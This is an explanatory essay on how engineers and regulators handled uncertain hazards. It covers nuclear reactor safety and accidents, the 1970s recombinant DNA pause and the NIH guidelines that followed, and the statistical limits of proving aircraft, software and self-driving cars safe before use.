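In the early 1960s no operating American reactor produced more than about 200 megawatts of electricity. Within a few years utilities were ordering reactors five or six times as powerful. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued construction permits for 38 reactors larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant, which did not start running until 1969. Walker and Wellock call this practice "design by extrapolation".

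Decay heat rises in proportion to a reactor's power. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so by the 1955 formula it would still produce 210 megawatts of heat one second after shutdown and more than 20 a day later. Manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings to match. In 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that the core of a large reactor might melt through the pressure vessel and then through the building's concrete floor. The problem became known as the "China syndrome", from engineers' joke that the core would keep going to China.

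Some advisers wanted stronger containment. One manufacturer proposed a core catcher, a water-cooled steel device under the vessel, but this would not help if pressure burst the building. GE argued instead for making emergency cooling so reliable that the core would not melt. A task force reported in October 1967 that a core was very unlikely to melt, but that if emergency cooling failed, containment could fail too. The AEC decided to rely mainly on preventing a meltdown.

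Wellock shows that a 1965 draft of the design criteria required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure, while the number of criteria rose from about two dozen to 70. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then engineers had counted on containment to prevent any consequences from even the worst accident. Afterwards they had to argue that a disaster was possible but extremely improbable.

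Proving that a core would not melt was much harder than proving that containment would hold. Engineers had to think of every combination of faults that might melt the core and estimate how likely each one was, whereas for containment they needed to know only the worst conditions inside it. When regulators asked how often the control rods might fail to shut down a reactor in an emergency, GE put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain thought they were between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

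Emergency cooling had hardly been tested. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained the coolant through a break in a model reactor with a core nine inches long, then injected emergency water. About 90 per cent of the water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The engineers had not predicted this, though the model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that a real system would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results from Congress.

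In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a cable seal. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work that year. New fire rules followed.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania accidentally shut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's main cooling loop. The chain reaction stopped automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open, but the instruments indicated that it had closed. As water escaped, emergency cooling started. The operators thought there was too much water in the reactor and turned the cooling off. More than two hours passed before anyone realised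 the valve was open, and about half the core melted.

The containment building trapped most of the fission products, protecting the public after prevention had failed. Regulators had stopped counting on this barrier in 1967. Morone and Woodhouse report that people within 50 miles received an average dose of less than 1 per cent of a year's natural background radiation. A presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, concluded that even if the whole core had melted, the building and the rock beneath it would probably have held most of the radioactivity.

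Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and assumed that a reactor protected against those would also survive smaller faults. GE had warned in the 1960s that small mishaps could lead to serious accidents. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full attempt to calculate the probability of reactor accidents, had also identified weaknesses that later contributed to this accident. But critics had found so many faults in the study's methods that the NRC partly withdrew its support in 1979.

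The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut off the emergency water. The core survived because the reactor was running at low power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Airlines had also failed to pass on word of a similar near miss before the 1974 crash near Dulles. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute to share such reports, and the NRC paid more attention to operators' training and mistakes.

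### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had switched off the emergency cooling and pulled out nearly all the control rods. In this type of reactor, boiling water could speed up the chain reaction instead of slowing it, as it did in BORAX-I. The control rods also had graphite tips, which briefly increased the reaction as the rods went in. When the operators began an emergency shutdown, the power surged and explosions tore the reactor apart. The reactor had no containment building that could hold the explosions.

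Engineers could have foreseen much of this. McCullough and colleagues had warned in 1955 that a reactor was particularly dangerous if a rise in power made it more reactive. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in 1992 that Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the rod tips at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The operators at Chernobyl did not know about it. After the accident, Soviet engineers modified the control rods and fuel in their other reactors of this type.

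When an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, the reactors shut down and the backup generators started, as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, which had been prepared for a wave of less than 6 metres. The water flooded generators and switchboards in the basements. Decay heat then melted the cores of three reactors, and hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded. One generator on higher ground kept running and saved two other reactors.

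The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but asked for more research instead of building defences. Japanese guidelines also told designers that they need not consider a long loss of all power, on the assumption that workers would soon restore it. After the 2011 accident, regulators in several countries required plants to keep portable pumps and generators.

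The table shows how much of two important fission products each accident released, in petabecquerels. One petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second. The figures for Chernobyl and Fukushima come from UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, and the iodine figure for Three Mile Island comes from the Kemeny Commission.

| Accident | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Early deaths from explosion or radiation |
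|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0.0006 | Almost none | 0 |
| Chernobyl | About 1,760 | About 85 | 30 |
| Fukushima | 100–500 | 6–20 | 0 |

Estimates of the later deaths from Chernobyl vary widely, mainly because they cover different populations. A group of UN agencies that included the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) expected up to 4,000 cancer deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. The WHO's estimate rises to 9,000 when it includes less contaminated parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Researchers at the WHO's cancer agency estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. These estimates assume that even very small doses carry a proportionate risk. Because this is difficult to confirm, UNSCEAR declined to project a total. The clearest effect was thyroid cancer in people exposed as children. By 2005 doctors had found more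 than 6,000 cases, many due to contaminated milk, and 15 of these patients had died.

UNSCEAR has found no illness among Fukushima residents that it could attribute to radiation. Two researchers at Stanford University estimated that the radiation would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. The Japanese government has accepted that one worker's fatal lung cancer was due to his exposure. Japanese authorities also attribute about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, mostly of elderly people, to the hardships that followed the disaster, including the evacuation. The evacuation reduced people's exposure to radiation, but it probably killed more people than the radiation did.

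Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had two very large releases, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. The AEC's informal goal around 1970 was no more than one major accident per million reactor-years. Two accidents are a small sample, and the AEC regulated neither plant, but the record still gives little reason to trust very small calculated probabilities.

### Did the precautions cost more lives than they saved?

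By the 1970s the nuclear industry argued that its reactors were safer than large dams and chemical plants, and that further changes mostly added cost. An AEC study in 1974 found that reactors due to open in the early 1970s took 3.5 hours of labour per kilowatt to build, while those due in the early 1980s would take 8.5. A later government study expected 13 to 18 hours by the mid-1980s. Safety changes caused part of this increase, and they may have caused deaths if they made utilities burn coal instead.

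Our World in Data, a research group based in Oxford, has compiled estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what a 1,000-megawatt plant produces in six weeks.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |

The nuclear figure depends on a low estimate for Chernobyl, but a high estimate still leaves the death rate far below coal's. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours. If Chernobyl eventually causes 38,000 deaths, the top of the WHO cancer agency's range, and Fukushima's 2,300 are added, the rate is about 0.4 deaths per terawatt-hour, one-sixtieth of the rate for coal.

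Germany provides more direct evidence. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced them.

Defenders of strict regulation reply that nuclear power's death rate is low partly because of the precautions. The accident at Three Mile Island would have been much worse without a containment building. Defenders can also point to reasons other than regulation for nuclear power's high costs. MIT engineers found in 2020 that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase.

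The German evidence is a strong argument against closing working reactors while coal plants are still running. It is much less useful for judging which safety rules were worth having, because a containment building and the seventieth design criterion do not offer the same protection for their cost. Engineers can use probability studies to compare precautions, despite the studies' poor record on rare disasters. One regulator, quoted in E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate*, saw this as a way to avoid piling "one safety system on the back of another".

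### American rules since 2025

In 2019, the NRC began work at Congress's direction on a way to license advanced reactors of any design (EIRP, 2026). It is now carrying out two later reforms, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*).

The executive order told the NRC to decide within 18 months whether a company may build and run a new reactor. It also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation are harmful. The deadline gives reviewers less time to find a fault, but a company must still prove its reactor is safe and get approval before loading fuel.

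The rules for test reactors changed more. A separate order that month created a programme in which private companies could run test reactors outside the national laboratories with Department of Energy approval instead of an NRC licence. The programme aimed to have at least three reactors running by 4 July 2026. Under Executive Order 14300, if the department has tested a design and found it safe, the NRC should not reconsider risks that the department has addressed.

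Reactors of these designs can therefore operate before the NRC reviews them, and their operation can supply some of the evidence for that review. The AEC also tested reactors before utilities bought them, but it put most of the early ones in the Idaho desert. The new programme also gives safety approval to a department that promotes nuclear power. The AEC had both roles when it approved construction of Fermi 1.

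## Recombinant DNA: a pause in research until the hazard was tested

American companies began building some nuclear reactors before anyone had settled the safety questions. In July 1974, by contrast, eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments until researchers understood the risks better or knew how to contain them, although nobody had shown the experiments to be dangerous.

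The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Cohen explains in *The Manipulation of Genes* that natural barriers normally keep unrelated organisms from exchanging DNA, the molecule that carries genes. In 1972 a laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular sites and leaves sticky ends, so any two pieces cut with it can join, whatever organisms they came from. A scientist could cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another, insert a toad gene, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divided, it would copy the toad gene too. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

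### From one experiment to a general pause

Concern about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into E. coli. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look cancerous. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Berg that June to object to putting such genes into a gut bacterium. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

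There was already some evidence about the risk from SV40 itself. Makers of early polio vaccines had grown the poliovirus in monkey kidney cells without knowing that many of the cells carried SV40, and several million people had received contaminated vaccine. About 100 scientists reviewed the subject in January 1973 and saw no sign that these people had more cancer, though a firm answer would need a larger study. This was reassuring about the virus, but it did not show whether a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes would be safe.

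Many molecular biologists also had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson describes laboratories where people worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that Berg was shocked to learn that other scientists were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

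The result was the Berg letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. The signatories feared that E. coli might pass new genes to bacteria that cause disease, or spread tumour-virus genes and increase cancer. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any data existed.

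The letter left scientists free to do most other gene splicing, though it asked them to think carefully before inserting any animal DNA. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause.

### Asilomar

In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide which experiments could resume. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 journalists.

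The experiments the scientists thought might be dangerous were the ones most likely to show whether the danger was real. The scientists also had too little relevant experience. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they had to admit that they had not done enough of this work.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted a partial solution called biological containment. As well as keeping bacteria inside the laboratory, scientists would use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside it.

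On the third evening a group of lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to agree on rules of their own. The next morning they voted to resume most experiments with safeguards and to keep putting off the riskiest. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. He had signed the Berg letter, but at Asilomar he called for ending the pause without adopting the strict categories that one panel had proposed.

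Science for the People, a group that included several biologists, had sent the conference an open letter arguing that biologists should not regulate this research alone. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. The day after the meeting ended, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, adopted the scientists' statement as interim rules.

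### Two barriers instead of one

In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that banned six types of experiment, including releasing recombinant organisms outdoors, growing more than ten litres of them, and transferring drug resistance to organisms that cause disease. The NIH could make exceptions if scientists showed that they had taken enough precautions. For every other experiment, the guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment that rose with the apparent danger.

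Physical containment had four levels, ranging from an ordinary laboratory with good working habits to one with air locks, showers and equipment to decontaminate the air. Biological containment had three levels. The lowest used K-12, a strain of E. coli taken from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since. The second required a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. The third also required tests in animals and people to confirm the weakness.

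Scientists could sometimes trade physical containment for biological containment. For many experiments with DNA from monkeys or humans, they could use either the most secure type of laboratory with a second-level strain or a less secure laboratory with a third-level strain. The two barriers were unlikely to fail for the same reason, since a leaking air lock would not affect how weak the bacteria were. If a worker spilled a billion cells of a second-level strain, no more than about ten should be able to perpetuate the foreign DNA.

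Many people outside the laboratories were not reassured. In the summer of 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opposed Harvard's plan to convert an old building into a laboratory for the riskier experiments. In 1977 members of Congress proposed 16 bills to regulate the research, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

### Testing the feared harm

To start an epidemic, a recombinant bacterium would have to escape the laboratory and settle in a person or animal, or pass its new genes to a bacterium that could. The new genes would also have to make the bacterium carrying them dangerous. Scientists could test these steps separately.

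Researchers first tested whether K-12 could survive in people. Morone and Woodhouse describe studies in which volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Over two years, researchers repeatedly tested the stools of 64 people who worked with K-12 and never found it. A review of almost 4,000 infections caught in laboratories found only two that involved any kind of E. coli, and neither had spread to another person.

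In June 1977, infectious disease experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 does not establish itself in the human gut. They added that antibiotics, starvation or low stomach acid might help it do so, and asked for more tests.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, supported the Berg letter and argued for tighter restrictions. He then spent much of the next two years developing a weakened strain for the second level of biological containment. Through this work he learned how poorly even ordinary K-12 survives outside the laboratory, and in April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson, the NIH director, that he no longer thought most experiments with it were dangerous.

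None of this showed what would happen if K-12 carried the genes of a dangerous virus. The NIH therefore paid for a worst-case test, in which scientists deliberately tried to create a harmful bacterium. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents but is not known to infect people. It infects mice so easily that the scientists would probably detect even a small amount of active virus.

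The researchers first tested what polyoma DNA could do without a bacterium. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that the DNA could infect mice when injected, but was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus. The average infective dose was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, about a thousand times as much or more, did not become infected. This comparison mattered because many scientists thought laboratory workers were most likely to pick up the bacteria by swallowing them.

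The team then put polyoma DNA into K-12 in a maximum-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They gave mice the bacteria, or recombinant DNA made with them, by mouth or injection, and looked for antibodies that would reveal an infection. Only one of the 13 combinations infected mice, at a much lower rate than the virus itself.

Most scientists concluded that polyoma DNA was safer to handle inside K-12 than as a virus. Critics replied that the one infection had followed a route that did not exist before gene splicing. This was true, but something less infectious than the natural virus is unlikely to start an epidemic. In a related test in hamsters, the altered organisms caused no tumours under normal conditions, but they did when the researchers had inserted two copies of the virus's DNA together, which could also happen by accident. These tests covered only a few combinations of virus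 and host, so they could not show that every experiment was safe.

Biologists also learned that most animal genes contain interrupting sequences that bacteria cannot remove, so an animal gene inserted at random into E. coli would rarely work.

The NIH made its first substantial changes to the rules at the end of 1978, when it reduced the biological containment required for K-12 experiments to the lowest level. In 1981 it exempted most K-12 experiments from the guidelines, and by the spring of 1982 the guidelines no longer banned any category of experiment.

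Morone and Woodhouse call this "our most definitive case" because it came closest to the system they recommend for avoiding catastrophe. Regulators guarded against the worst possibilities first, tested whether the danger was real, concentrated on the most common host and the worst fears, and changed the rules as they learned. They could do this because the hazard was unusually easy to contain and test.

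### Did the precautions work, or was there no hazard?

By 1988 scientists had done thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to health. That may be because the precautions prevented accidents or because the experiments were never dangerous.

The best way to tell whether the precautions prevented illness would be to compare the same experiments with and without them. The NIH made a rough comparison possible when it relaxed the rules. If containment had been preventing illness, cases should have appeared as laboratories gave it up. Scientists have now worked with recombinant K-12 under light precautions for more than 40 years, with no known epidemic. This is strong evidence that ordinary K-12 experiments posed little danger, but weaker evidence about mild or slow illnesses, which people might not connect with the work. To detect those, researchers would need to compare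 the health of people who handled recombinant bacteria with that of people who handled the ordinary strain.

The record of K-12 is not much help in judging the experiments that the NIH originally banned. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had added a mouse gene to mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist mousepox, and even some vaccinated mice. The scientists had made a more dangerous virus by accident, so the general fear behind the Berg letter was reasonable even though K-12 turned out to be an unlikely source of danger.

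Watson came to regret signing the letter. He thought he and his colleagues had frightened the public and held up useful research over a danger for which they had no evidence. Waclaw Szybalski, a geneticist who voted against the Asilomar statement, later recalled being "strongly opposed". The rules did hinder research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to Porton Down, a British government laboratory, to find secure enough facilities. Its rivals at the company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by making the gene from chemicals, and they produced human insulin in bacteria that year.

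Watson's criticism is less convincing for 1974 than for later years. When he signed the letter, nobody had tested whether the feared harm would occur, and the general pause that followed lasted only seven months. By June 1977 the experts at Falmouth had good evidence that K-12 was a poor coloniser, yet most of the strict rules stayed in force for another 18 months.

Other critics thought scientists relaxed too soon. They suspected that biologists had stopped expressing doubts because they feared laws that would restrict their work, and noted that the NIH both funded and regulated the research. Morone and Woodhouse reply that the Atomic Energy Commission also had both roles, yet experts went on arguing about reactors. This is a fair answer, but the timing gives the critics some support. Leading biologists were already telling Congress in 1977 that the early fears were exaggerated, and the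 polyoma results were not published until 1979. The biologists may have been responding to the K-12 studies, to the 16 bills, or to both.

### Why scientists could agree to stop

In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the people who ran them knew one another. Berg could choose the final guest list for Asilomar himself. Many laboratories relied on grants from the NIH, which also funded some European groups, so a scientist who ignored its rules risked losing funding. There were no commercial products yet, so a pause cost nobody any sales.

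Containment also required fairly few resources. The most secure laboratories were scarce, but once a weakened strain existed, other laboratories could grow their own. Above all, scientists could test whether the hazards they feared were real within a few years and without exposing the public, which gave them a way to end the restrictions.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. As with recombinant DNA, the pause was easy to impose because the researchers shared a funder. But this time nobody could safely test whether an altered virus would spread among people, so the government had to rely on estimates from models and records of laboratory accidents. Scientists still disagreed about the risk when funding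 resumed in December 2017, with an extra review for the most dangerous proposals.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a broader category of work that could make pathogens more harmful. He also ended funding for such research in countries including China and Iran, and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they missed the deadline. A funding pause cannot stop privately funded work, so the order also called for a plan to control research that receives no federal funding.

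Mirror-image bacteria, which do not exist yet, would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating them, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make them, and funders not to fund the work, unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, though it has no power to impose one.

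Scientists can agree to this pause fairly easily because nobody is close to making a mirror-image bacterium and no industry depends on one. It will be harder to know when to end the pause, since the most direct test of the danger would require creating the organism. During the pause, researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce.

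## What testing before use can and cannot show

Experiments on volunteers and mice settled much of the argument about recombinant DNA within a few years, because biologists mostly needed to know whether K-12 bacteria could survive in the gut or spread an infection at all. Everyone knows that an airliner can crash, so aircraft builders instead have to show that crashes will be extremely rare, and testing for rarer accidents takes longer.

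### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, and that failures are independent, so one does not make another more or less likely. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

P = e^(−λn).

This chance shrinks as the rate rises, so a long run without failure is evidence against high rates. Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would have produced such a good result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

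e^(−λn) = 0.05,

which gives λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or λ ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: n hours without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n failures per hour. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show it. The rule works the same way for miles, flights or rides.

Staff at the hypothetical stair-chair firm made a thousand trips before it sold a chair, and no tank burst. By the rule of three, that result could not rule out three bursts per thousand trips, or 300 during the 100,000 rides of the first year of public use. The rule would also have misled the firm about rust, because it applies only when the failure rate is constant, and a rusting tank gets weaker every year. Even a million trips on new chairs would not have revealed the danger.

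### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system at this limit would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the target is less extreme than it sounds.

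By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a given type of failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below one per billion hours. A hundred aircraft flying continuously log 876,000 hours a year, so the test would take about 3,400 years.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure.

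Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and each stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. Engineers can sometimes shorten testing by feeding in inputs faster than they would arrive in service. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received one input a day and took a tenth of a second to process it, engineers could in theory test it to their standard in about 16 months. But a flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, which leaves almost no idle time to cut.

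Another method is to repair each fault as it appears and project the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met their standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years. The other programs would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

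Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults early and are left with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can be confident that it hasn't only by running the program for a long time again.

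They also calculated that, for an observer with no other information, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who concludes from the same test that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have more or less believed that beforehand, so the confidence comes mainly from whatever justified the earlier belief.

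Butler and Finelli predicted that without a major change in design methods, computers in life-critical systems would cause disasters more and more often. This was too pessimistic for airliners, since the jets whose computers keep them within safe limits have the lowest fatal accident rate of any generation of jets. But the statistical argument was about what builders can demonstrate before an aircraft enters service, and airlines established that low rate by flying the jets for decades.

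### Self-driving cars

Testing should be easier for cars than for airliners because cars crash much more often, but it could still take years to show that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates the distance required. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

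That is the minimum, because it assumes a test with no deaths. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to measure that rate to within 20 per cent, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show an injury rate below that of human drivers. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

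Google's project became Waymo, whose robotaxis now carry paying passengers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. More than 90 million of those miles came in the previous six months, judging by the earlier total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That paper also summarises a study of insurance claims that Waymo did with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

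The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federal crash reports for driverless vehicles with police crash records for human drivers.

| Study | Who did it | Driverless miles | Measure | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
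| Waymo, to June 2026 | Company | 271 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| | | | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Insurance claims | Company and reinsurer | 25 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |
| | | | Property damage claims | 88% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24 | Independent | About 50 million | Crashes a driver would report to police | 68% fewer |
| | | | Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer |

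The company's figure for injuries and the independent one are close, which makes both more believable. But the IIHS study is not wholly independent, because it relies on the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. It also depends on the researchers' judgement about which minor crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They kept only 22 per cent of 736 reports, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

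None of this establishes how often the cars are involved in deaths. Waymo's total of 271 million miles is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it was not free of deaths. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper's report on the company's figures, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit the rider. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. A single death raises the three in the rule of three to about 4.7, and the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The newspaper's count covers only the year to May 2026, and any death in the rest of the miles would raise the distance further.

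The comparison with the national death rate is also rough. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo also updates its software, so the 271 million miles were not all driven by the same version. There is strong evidence that these cars cause fewer injuries on the streets where they operate, but most of it came from public service. Waiting for that evidence before allowing any public use could have led to more deaths if the cars were safer than human drivers all along.

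### What certification relies on instead

Regulators certify airliners without waiting 3,400 years. They left software errors out of the one-in-a-billion calculation. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance from the 1980s and early 1990s, which concluded that methods for estimating software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Under that guidance, developers were asked to follow good practice and document it. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators still wanted a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that could not demonstrate it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the difficulty of demonstrating such a rate is also recognised in IEC 61508, an international safety standard issued in 2010.

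For the rest of the aircraft, builders combine several kinds of evidence, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

Engineers can test a part to destruction by loading it until it breaks. If it survives loads well beyond anything it will meet in service, they can trust it with ordinary loads without testing it for billions of hours. This assumes that they know which stress matters and that a part which survives more of it will also survive less. This reasoning failed in De Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet, because an earlier overload had made the test section last longer than the cabins in service. Software has no equivalent load to increase, since a program may handle heavy traffic perfectly and still fail on one unusual input.

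Aircraft, like reactors, have backups, such as several computers that vote on each answer, but testing may not show whether those backups fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose a shared weakness makes them fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was over 300 times more reliable than it was.

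Programs that different people write tend to share weaknesses. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. They add that using several versions is still more reliable than using one, but the gain is much smaller than one would calculate by multiplying their failure rates.

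In fault analysis, engineers list the ways parts can fail, estimate how often each failure will happen, and work out which combinations would cause an accident. This can reveal a weak point before anything is built. But the analysis depends on the list being complete and on people and machines responding as the analysts expect, and Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond in the 737 MAX. Mathematical proof has a similar limit, because it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. A calculated chance of one in a billion means little if the reasoning behind it is much more likely than that to contain a mistake.

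**Experience with similar designs.** A manufacturer that has built ten successful aircraft has earned some trust in the eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much. Someone who starts with no opinion about a design method, and then sees it succeed n times out of n, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

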